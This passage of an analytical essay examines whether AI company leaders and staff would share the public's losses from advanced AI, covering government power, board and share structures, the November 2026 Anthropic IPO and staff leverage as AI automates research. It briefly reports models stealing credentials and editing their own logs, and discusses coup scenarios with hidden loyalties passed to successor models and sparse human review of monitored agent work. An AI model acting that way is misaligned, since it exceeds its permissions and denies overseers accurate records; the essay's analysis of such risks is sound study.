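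Davidson then asked whether this could happen even if developers knew how to align AI fully. It could if they stopped offering truthful systems because customers disliked the answers, and then believed their own marketing, leaving owners and employees without truthful AI advice too. Davidson found this scenario coherent but doubted it would happen, because a company could keep a truthful model for internal use and its employees would have good reason to want one.

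Davidson has two broader doubts. The first is that cultures often change because older generations die, and they might stop dying. The second is that partial misalignment may not last, because millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years at more than a hundred times human speed. Either they would largely fix the problem, or they would be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is the familiar risk of AI that seeks power. A commenter replied to the first point that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they stop working and fall out of touch. Nearly everyone's influence may fade this way in a gradual scenario.

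The companies already plan to move from using AI to depending on it. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, with people eventually only reading results and reviewing reports. A chief executive would then still make the final decision, but it would be based on reports that AI systems had written about their own successors.

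Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* cites a report by the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making authority to superintelligent AI, and think that in certain circumstances it should. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI-led government a "terrible idea". Davidson is more open to it, arguing that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Leaders who share Davidson's view would not regard giving up power as a harm, so they would have no reason to avoid it.

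### Losing power to the state

If AI does what its owners want, the government is the most obvious threat to a company leader. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post from Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Presidents and other heads of government play a part in more than half of that risk. The most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or that an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by a company leader add up to only about 8%.

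The figure for company leaders is lower mainly because officials in their own government would probably notice a company's growing power and could step in. The figures are rough, with wide ranges, because nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. They are useful mainly for their proportions, with company-led routes making up about a third of the total ($8/23 \approx 0.35$).

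The remaining 92% includes futures in which power stays widely spread and company leaders keep a normal amount of it, so it is not their chance of losing power. It also includes the alliance between a head of government and an AI company, whose leader might be among the 25. The estimate leaves out futures in which leaders lose power to AI, because it assumes that AI systems obey the people who control them.

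In 2026, the US government showed that it could keep a leading AI company's best products off the market. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the episode as part of a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

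The other case went better for Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Such laws let the government exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. On August 27, a federal court in northern California ruled that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the timeline in AllMind's investor guide, *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

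These cases support nonplus's claim that the government can hurt a company quickly, but Anthropic's leaders kept their positions in both. The Pentagon case also shows that one branch of government can protect a company from another. That protection helps leaders as long as officials obey the courts.

Officials may also choose not to use the power they have. On September 29, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch, and President Trump signed it too. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties (Görgen 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). This weakens the claim that a government could see a company becoming too powerful. Companies can also keep their best systems for internal use, and officials may then know little about what those systems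 can do.

Governments could lose the ability to stop a company as well. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could mean a far larger difference in what the systems can do. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every $d$ months and that one company is $m$ months ahead. Its advantage is then

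$$2^{m/d}.$$

If AI capability doubles every year, a company with a three-month lead has AI about 19% more capable than its rivals'. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes its AI about 90 times as capable. Cotra thinks police and armed forces might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection, even from the company itself. If the AI obeyed the chief executive instead of the legal chain of command, the government would have lost its means of resisting the company.

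A reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies. The two views are compatible if the outcome depends on when the government acts. It can probably take control while several companies are roughly level, but may be unable to once a single company is far ahead.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes an outcome in between. In its invented scenario, the US government merges all AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Those systems quietly favour the company, and its executives eventually become strong enough to seize control but don't need to. By then the industry's leaders effectively control the government, despite its formal takeover of AI development.

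AI company leaders could lose power to the state early, while there is still time to change course. This does little to support the shared-fate argument, because fear of the state would make leaders cautious only about whatever provokes officials. A chief executive who fears nationalisation has a reason to avoid a spectacular accident, and perhaps also to conceal a dangerous capability or befriend the president. That fear would not discourage the company from replacing accountants with AI, particularly if officials like the resulting growth and tax revenue.

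### Losing power to rivals, investors or the board

Company leaders often lose power for ordinary business reasons, and this could happen long before AI or the state displaced them. Rivals are the most immediate danger, since customers can easily switch between similar AI systems. But fear of rivals discourages caution, because a leader who slows down suffers the loss soon, while the harm that caution prevents is years away and would fall first on other people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share sale as a warning that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry.

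Investors are a weaker threat, at least at Anthropic. Before Anthropic filed for its IPO, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained that the founders' combined stake alone would give them only a limited say after the IPO. Founders such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap solved this problem with shares that carry extra votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) instead separates voting power from financial ownership. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the filing sets up five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale.

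| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
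| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares exist. Investors who dislike how the founders run Anthropic can complain or sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders, even if every other shareholder joins them. The general vote also elects the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The Class F share carries no claim on profits, so its voting power isn't tied to a financial stake.

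The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the more serious check. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so trustees who control most of the board's seats could in principle remove Amodei. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the founders could run the company indefinitely, and the Trust would take charge only once enough founders had left. He adds that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety.

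If that reading is right, Anthropic's founders are safe from the board as long as they agree with each other and keep their staff's support. A single founder is less secure, because the seven founders hold the 50.1% jointly and the other six might disagree. Staff may be the more important restraint on founders, since employees' votes and their willingness to work both matter.

OpenAI has a different structure but raises similar doubts. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint all the company's directors, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. Fortune (2026) spoke to Fried, whose paper argues that corporate guardians of this kind harmed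 investors and undermined the mission they were supposed to protect. Altman selected the company's current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on it. Fried thinks the directors are no more constrained than in 2023, but doubts they will do "anything crazy" soon.

Fried's complaint is partly that directors have too much freedom, so it doesn't show that Altman is safe from them. But it does suggest that a board's formal powers don't reliably predict what it will do in a crisis. In 2023, the directors used their legal power to remove Altman but couldn't make the decision last.

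Even if a board replaced its chief executive, it would mostly be moving power to another leader, who would face the same competitors and might be equally insulated from the public's losses. Boards would strengthen the deterrent only if they removed leaders for recklessness more readily than for falling behind.

### Keeping power

The remaining possibility is that leaders don't lose power. One way this could happen is through a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that could make a coup possible: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties that others can't easily detect, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A ruler who today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate could then manage with very few people.

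Leaders could also end up in control without trying to seize it. In Davidson's notes on gradual disempowerment, elites let markets and culture take their course, which removes everyone else's influence while the people who own capital and control AI keep theirs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described what this might look like. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers the most generous benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes.

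This is worse for the shared-fate argument than a late loss, as a small change to the earlier algebra shows. Suppose a leader still receives a fraction $s$ of the benefit $b$ but bears a different fraction, $r$, of the expected loss $pL$. Going faster is then in the leader's interest if

$$b > \frac{r}{s}\,pL.$$

The shared-fate argument assumes $r = s$. If a leader's loss comes late or is only partial, $r$ is smaller but still above zero, so a large enough danger would still make the leader slow down. If leaders lose nothing, $r = 0$ and any benefit justifies going faster, however badly everyone else suffers. If the catastrophe for others is that a few leaders gain control, $r$ is negative for a leader who values control, and making that outcome more likely adds to the appeal of going faster.

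The difference also affects what leaders do once the harm to others has begun. A founder who expects to lose control to AI in 20 years has a selfish reason to keep voters and courts strong, because the founder may need them as allies. That reason doesn't apply to a founder who expects to stay in control, who might see voters and courts as obstacles.

Very few people could end up sharing control, which partly restores the deterrent. If 100 company leaders and senior officials are plausible contenders and at most 25 can share control, at least 75 will lose. 80,000 Hours argues that preventing extreme concentration is in the interest of most powerful people today, because they might otherwise lose out to rivals. Whether they act on that interest depends on how they judge their own chances. Founders of leading AI companies have already succeeded against long odds, and a founder who expects to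 be among the 25 may prefer to race.

No leader knows which of these futures will happen, so the fear of losing power to misaligned AI still gives all of them some reason to be cautious. That reason weakens as alignment improves. Making AI reliably obey its owners would remove one of the gravest dangers to the public, which is also the main danger that leaders share with everyone else.

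## Could AI company staff lose influence before the public does?

If leaders have little personal reason for caution, their staff might still hold them back. Staff know what the company is building, and until recently nobody could build it without them. But AI companies are automating their own research and engineering ahead of most other work, so staff could lose influence over these companies while the public still has votes, courts and regulators. Many would remain rich from their shares, but that wealth wouldn't give them a say in what the company builds.

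### What staff can withhold

Staff can influence a company most directly by refusing a task. If only five people know how to train a certain kind of model and all five object to a project, the company has to persuade them or drop it. Once an AI system can do the training, a manager can give it the task instead. Resignation hurts the company more than refusal, because the company also loses what the person knows and a rival may gain it. That harm shrinks as AI systems acquire the same knowledge.

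Leaking depends more on what employees know than on the work they do. An employee who is easy to replace can still send a document to a journalist, so this kind of influence could outlast the others. It would weaken if employees saw only summaries written by AI systems, or if the company employed fewer people who might object.

Staff can also slow the work down, and partial automation may at first make this more effective. Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI then does 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, while people still do the other 10 days' worth themselves. The project now takes

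$$10 + \frac{90}{10} = 19 \text{ days}.$$

If those people take twice as long, they add 10 days, which would have lengthened the original project by 10% but lengthens the automated one by 53%. The few people who do the work AI can't may therefore gain leverage, until AI learns to do that work or the company decides to skip it.

OpenAI's staff showed how strong this leverage could be in November 2023. Within three days of the board dismissing Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and Altman return. They threatened to leave otherwise for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned two days later, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The staff had no legal say, but they won because the company was worth little without them and the board could not replace them.

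The revolt is weaker evidence that staff can make a company cautious. They used their leverage to restore a leader, and many had money at stake in a planned share sale. Microsoft's offer to hire them also meant they risked little by carrying out their threat to quit. Staff who wanted to slow development would probably struggle to get nine in ten colleagues to agree, or to find a rich company willing to hire them all for that purpose.

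If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's work, the outcome would have depended on who controlled the AI systems. The board could have let the staff leave if it controlled them. If the chief executive did, he might have ignored his dismissal without needing the staff's help.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimates that its AI model, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is one of several indicators in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家, a Chinese news site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks,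 and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but was fully autonomous in none of it.

Claude models did the rating, so they may have misjudged their own contribution. The 26% also doesn't measure how much leverage staff have lost. An engineer who supervises AI-led work can still stop it, but the company may now be able to replace that engineer with anyone else who can supervise the work. A company could also automate thousands of routine tests while still relying on a few people to decide which model to train next.

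According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale, Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much engineers still matter. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value.

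METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on research directly. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

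Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. Even if the doubling is right, it doesn't show that Anthropic needs its staff less, because AI may only have made each researcher's work more valuable. That would raise $v$ in the earlier formula without lowering $c$, the cost of replacing staff.

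Tests of what AI can do without help are better evidence about $c$. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on longer and harder tasks. Public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks were mostly software tasks with checkable answers.

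In the same update, the models did worse on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers who decide what is worth testing therefore seem harder to replace than engineers who write the tests.

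This advantage may not last long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment using difficult moments in real research sessions, when someone had to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work isn't much harder to automate than the work AI already does, but METR's results on judgement give some reason to doubt this.

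After reading METR's assessment, Tom Davidson concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had realised, though he still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow progress later (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Such a shortage would help some staff keep their leverage, but only while people chose experiments better than AI, because a company that can run only a few experiments benefits more from someone who chooses them well.

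### If leaders no longer need their staff

The companies intend to automate this work. Piper argues that people wrongly see AI companies as mainly making consumer products or trying to replace other people's jobs, when "they are trying to automate their *own* jobs." OpenAI has announced strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

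In Piper's description of that future, hundreds of thousands of AI agents do the research, and reports on new models reach the person in charge faster than anyone could read them. Junior staff would know even less, so they would have little to refuse or leak.

Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that people could inspect little of the work AI agents do. IT之家 reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. Employees depend on the system to pick the right 50, though it may well do so.

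In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues considered what could happen if a leader replaced all their staff with AI loyal only to that leader. A ruler with such a workforce could replace even the supporters who had helped in a coup.

The employees who train and test an AI company's models are the people most likely to notice if a model secretly serves the chief executive. If AI systems loyal to the chief executive had replaced those employees, the executive could order those systems to build the same hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would design its successors, and the loyalty could continue without any other human knowing. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of this kind, particularly if they have already replaced their employees.

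The argument requires AI that surpasses leading human experts and does what a company's leaders want. Current systems don't reliably do what they want. Piper lists cases in which models stole credentials or edited their own logs, sometimes without being asked. A chief executive planning a coup could hardly trust such systems. But companies are trying to make their models more obedient, and if they succeed, they will also remove this obstacle to a coup.

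A chief executive would also have to hide the secret loyalty from existing staff, who could discover and expose it while people still train and inspect models. Davidson and colleagues propose that companies set rules against misuse and audit their models for secret loyalties. An AI workforce trained to refuse illegal orders might replace some of the restraint that staff provide now. The leaders whose orders it might refuse would decide whether to train it that way, so staff would need to press for this while the company still depended on them.

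### Why companies still need people

For now, AI companies can't run without their staff. People supervise even the work that Claude leads, and by June 2026 human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Reviewers are therefore like the people doing the last 10 days of work in the example above. A company under pressure could let AI review the code instead, but it would then have to trust AI to catch AI's mistakes.

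Losing senior researchers would also hurt a company because of what they know. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Many of the people who produced that information could leave for a rival. The leading companies are only months apart, so a few departures might erase a company's lead even if AI could do the researchers' daily work. But this knowledge goes out of date quickly, and researchers who no longer follow the details of the work will have less of it.

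Automation also doesn't take away the votes of Anthropic's employees, and the founders may need their support to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But automation could shrink the staff to a much smaller group that the company's leaders chose to keep.

Staff have also organised across companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement shows that many employees are willing to express concern publicly about the pace of their industry. But it is a poor test of staff leverage, because employees weren't asking for anything these leaders opposed and the statement doesn't threaten to withhold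 work.

### Should cautious staff leave?

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports reported that by early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

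Resignations can encourage others to speak. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) writes that he had already left Anthropic to join METR and meant to write about it at some point, but did so that week because of Coxon. Benton argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, staff who persuade one company to slow down may achieve less than people who can put pressure on all of them.

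Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, broadened this advice in October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has a stake in this advice, since the letter also invites readers to join a small community of organisations that includes LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build safer AI. But the letter acknowledges that people who stay have far more information and resources than the public.

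Someone who resigns can no longer refuse a task or see the next model before its release, and the company may hire a less cautious replacement. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain will be less likely to object. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got what they wanted by threatening to leave, without having to resign. A similar threat over safety could be more powerful than the same number of resignations spread over a year, because each person who leaves alone weakens any later joint threat.

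When employees leave also matters. Someone who has more influence inside the company than they would have outside it loses nothing by staying another month, unless waiting reduces the influence they would have after leaving. As AI automates their work, waiting probably does reduce it. A researcher who leaves while directing important work can describe that work from experience, which gives journalists a reason to listen. A year later, the same researcher might have spent most of their time reading AI-written reports and have less firsthand knowledge to share.

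People find it hard to judge that moment for themselves. Bengio admits he once used "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. The letter also quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Staff who think this way have already given up much of their leverage, whether or not AI can do their jobs.

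Bengio's advice seems right for people whose work has little effect on what the company does, especially if they can move to an evaluator or regulator. It is less convincing for the few who can still stop a dangerous project or organise their colleagues. Moving to an evaluator also gives people less freedom to speak than leaking does, since METR had to accept redactions that a leaker could ignore.

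### Staff as a source of caution

If Todd's extrapolation is roughly right, a company could stop needing its staff's cooperation within a year or two. This date, $t_S$, may come well before $t_W$, when outsiders lose the ability to intervene. Staff would then suffer a personal loss early enough to matter, while leaders might not suffer one until much later. In principle, this gives staff the kind of reason for caution that the shared-fate argument attributes to everyone who builds AI.

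That reason affects the company only while staff can act on it. Before $t_S$, they can demand protections that will work without them, such as audits for secret loyalties and outside evaluators with real access. Anthropic has said it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Staff could press for those evaluators' right to publish their findings. After $t_S$, employees might be just as worried, but the company could operate without them.

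Staff who favour handing authority to superintelligent AI may not see their own declining influence as a loss. Others may notice it too late, because being promoted from writing code to supervising a hundred agents feels like gaining influence. Much of what outsiders know about automated AI research comes from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Employees who speak out are one of the few other sources. If they lost sight of the work before $t_W$, the public would lose that source, and voters and officials could still have the power to intervene but not know that they needed to.

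## Can insiders sell their shares or leave before the costs reach them?

Many insiders at AI companies can already sell some of their shares, and some have cashed out large sums. The money protects them if their company fails, but much less if people in general lose their influence, which is the harm gradual disempowerment would bring.

### How insiders turn shares into cash

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. These are hard to sell while a company is private, because they don't trade on a public market and the company can usually block a transfer. Staff can sell some through a tender offer, a sale to investors organised for staff of a private company. They may want to do so simply to cover a tax bill. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, points out that staff can owe tax on their shares before they are able to sell any.

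Wilson reports an estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares privately in the five years to June 2026. Employees received less than that because the estimate includes investors' sales. OpenAI had held at least eight sales, which paid its employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic, a younger company, held its first in May 2025 and another in early 2026.

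These insiders took money out while most workers had lost nothing to AI, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement even by June 2026. That is earlier than the most damaging order of dates requires. But $t_E$ is the date when insiders can escape a substantial part of the later cost, so taking money out counts only if the money would protect them from that much of it.

An initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public, gives insiders two more ways to sell. They can include some of their own shares in the offering or sell on the stock market afterwards. A lock-up agreement usually bars insiders from selling on the market for a set time after the IPO, so that they don't flood it with shares. The customary period is 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

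### Anthropic's offering in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, of which the company received about $91.6 billion, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

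The other $1.96 billion went to Anthropic's seven co-founders. They were the only existing shareholders who sold in the offering itself, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 七名联合创始人拟在 IPO 中各套现 2.5 亿美元* when the company announced its expected price range on November 10. At the middle of that range, $74 a share, the founders would have received $1.75 billion. They sold the planned 23,648,646 shares, but at a higher price. Each received about $280 million before fees and tax for about 1.4% of their stake, and kept roughly 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price.

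By contrast, no existing shareholders sold in the SpaceX or Cerebras offerings earlier in the year, according to The Standard. The staff's terms were more unusual than the founders'. Under the prospectus, the legal document that sets out an offering's terms, directors, officers, employees and consultants other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, without waiting 180 days, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Former employees and consultants could sell too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the draft terms capped these sales at 10% of the group's shares under lock-up.

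| Date | What insiders may sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million shares belonging to non-founder directors, officers, and current and former employees and consultants |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million more shares |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million more |
| January 19, 2027 | Up to 353 million more |
| February 2, 2027 | Up to 353 million more |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | About 1.7 billion more |
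| About 180 days after trading began | Up to 29% of each founder's shares |

More shares become available for sale after each set of results until none are locked up. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) is the source for the founders' terms and also reports that employees may sell another 35% of their shares after the results for 2026.

At $83 each, the 315 million shares available on the first day were worth about $26 billion, nearly twice the $14 billion that insiders at both companies had cashed out privately in five years. If the seven founders each sold 29% of their remaining shares at that price at their next opportunity, they would together receive about $40 billion, 20 times what they made in the offering.

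Nobody outside the company knows how much staff sold on the first day, because officers and directors have to report their trades but other employees don't. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, and the total doesn't separate shares sold by employees from those sold by funds that had bought at $83 that morning. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) cites reports that about 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in shares. The average is about $44 million each, although early employees probably hold far more than recent ones.

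Some early investors tried to sell before trading began. *Anthropic’s IPO is reportedly oversubscribed as founders sell $1.75bn* (Dina, 2026) describes a broker offering a block of up to $500 million for a fee of 3–5% above the IPO price. Anthropic doesn't recognise transfers it hasn't approved, so anyone who bought that way took a legal risk.

### What a sale protects against

Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares, sells a fifth of them and keeps the $2 million in cash. If the share price then falls by 90%, the remaining shares are worth $0.8 million and the employee has $2.8 million altogether. Without the sale, they would have had $1 million.

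In general, suppose someone with shares worth $W$ sells a fraction $f$, after which the price falls by a fraction $d$. Let $h$ be the share of their property claims that banks, courts and governments still honour. They keep

$$hW\left[f + (1-f)(1-d)\right].$$

Selling more (a larger $f$) helps whenever the price falls, as long as $h$ is above zero. If $h = 0$, nobody honours the claims and the employee has nothing, however many shares they sold. This example ignores tax and assumes that the same institutions protect cash and shares, which is roughly true of a bank deposit and a brokerage account.

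The employee would also regret selling if the share price rose, which could easily happen in relative disempowerment. If the shares tripled, the employee would have $26 million after the sale, compared with $30 million if they had kept everything. The sale therefore protects them mainly against ordinary business trouble, such as losing customers to a rival, a market crash or nationalisation with little compensation. Anthropic could go bankrupt because another company automated the economy faster, and its former staff would be glad they had sold, but they would still live in the economy that company had automated.

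Cash may be a poor asset to hold in absolute disempowerment. If shortages of land and energy raise the cost of living tenfold, $2 million will buy what $200,000 buys now. Someone who owned farmland or a share in a power station instead would do better, but only while a government enforced their ownership. Even if it did, their wealth might not preserve their influence, for the reasons Kulveit gave in his exchange with Davidson.

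Even if the share price fell 90%, each founder would still have about $2 billion in shares, so they didn't need another $280 million from selling shares to stay rich. The cash would matter only if the shares became almost worthless, because it would then pay for a very comfortable life that someone who had sold nothing could no longer afford.

Barnett argues that equity gives AI companies a reason to avoid catastrophe. The founders still have that reason because they have kept almost all of their shares. Many employees may sell a larger fraction of theirs over the next year, which would weaken their reason. In a gradual scenario, though, shareholders might profit from other people's loss of influence, so someone who had sold everything would have less financial reason to speed that loss up.

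### Resigning, moving abroad and building shelters

People who resign may avoid blame for what the company does next, and they can speak more freely, as Coxon and Benton did. But resigning doesn't change who controls AI or whether their votes still count. It may not end their financial interest either, because former employees usually keep the shares they have already earned. At Anthropic, they could sell on the first day of trading, along with current staff. Someone who resigned over the danger could therefore still make a lot of money if the company ignored the warning.

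Leaving has sometimes put shares at risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He believed refusing would cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox reported on the agreements.

Moving abroad helps with dangers confined to one country, such as a tax, a riot or a hostile government. Peter Thiel, one of OpenAI's original donors, became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending only 12 days there, and later bought a large estate on the South Island. In 2022 the district council refused him permission to build a lodge on it. Thiel's motives may have had nothing to do with AI, but the refusal shows that even a billionaire needs local officials to approve his refuge. He would also need police to protect it. If AI weakened those institutions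 in New Zealand too, moving there would achieve little.

Moving abroad might do more for an insider who expects gradual disempowerment to affect some countries less than others. A country that taxes AI companies heavily and shares the revenue could remain a pleasant place to live for longer than others. The insider would need to arrive while that country still welcomed foreigners, and would depend on the government's payments or protection like everyone else.

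Several leaders of AI companies have also prepared for emergencies. Sam Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. He worried about a synthetic virus and nuclear war as well as hostile AI. In 2023, Wired reported that Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii would include an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet with its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg has since played it down, likening it to a basement. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. There is no public evidence that OpenAI built one.

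A shelter could save someone's life in an epidemic, a short war or the kind of uprising against AI companies that Jedlička describes. But it is badly suited to gradual disempowerment, because there may be no particular day when it makes sense to go inside. A household with two years' food would come out into a world where people had even less influence. The leaders in Davidson's bunker scenario are safe only because their AI systems still obey them, and the bunker wouldn't restore control if the systems stopped obeying. In a 2023 interview with the Wall Street Journal, Altman said none of his own preparations would help if AGI went wrong.

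None of these precautions restores lost influence, but they could still make a leader less cautious, because deterrence depends on what the leader expects. A founder who wrongly believes that an estate abroad will keep their family safe is less deterred than one who knows it would do little.

### Are insiders rushing to sell?

If insiders expected a disaster soon, they might sell whatever they could. In July 2026 they seemed to be holding on to their shares. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that brokers who arrange private sales said almost no one was willing to sell Anthropic shares. The few sales that took place implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion, up 550% in a year.

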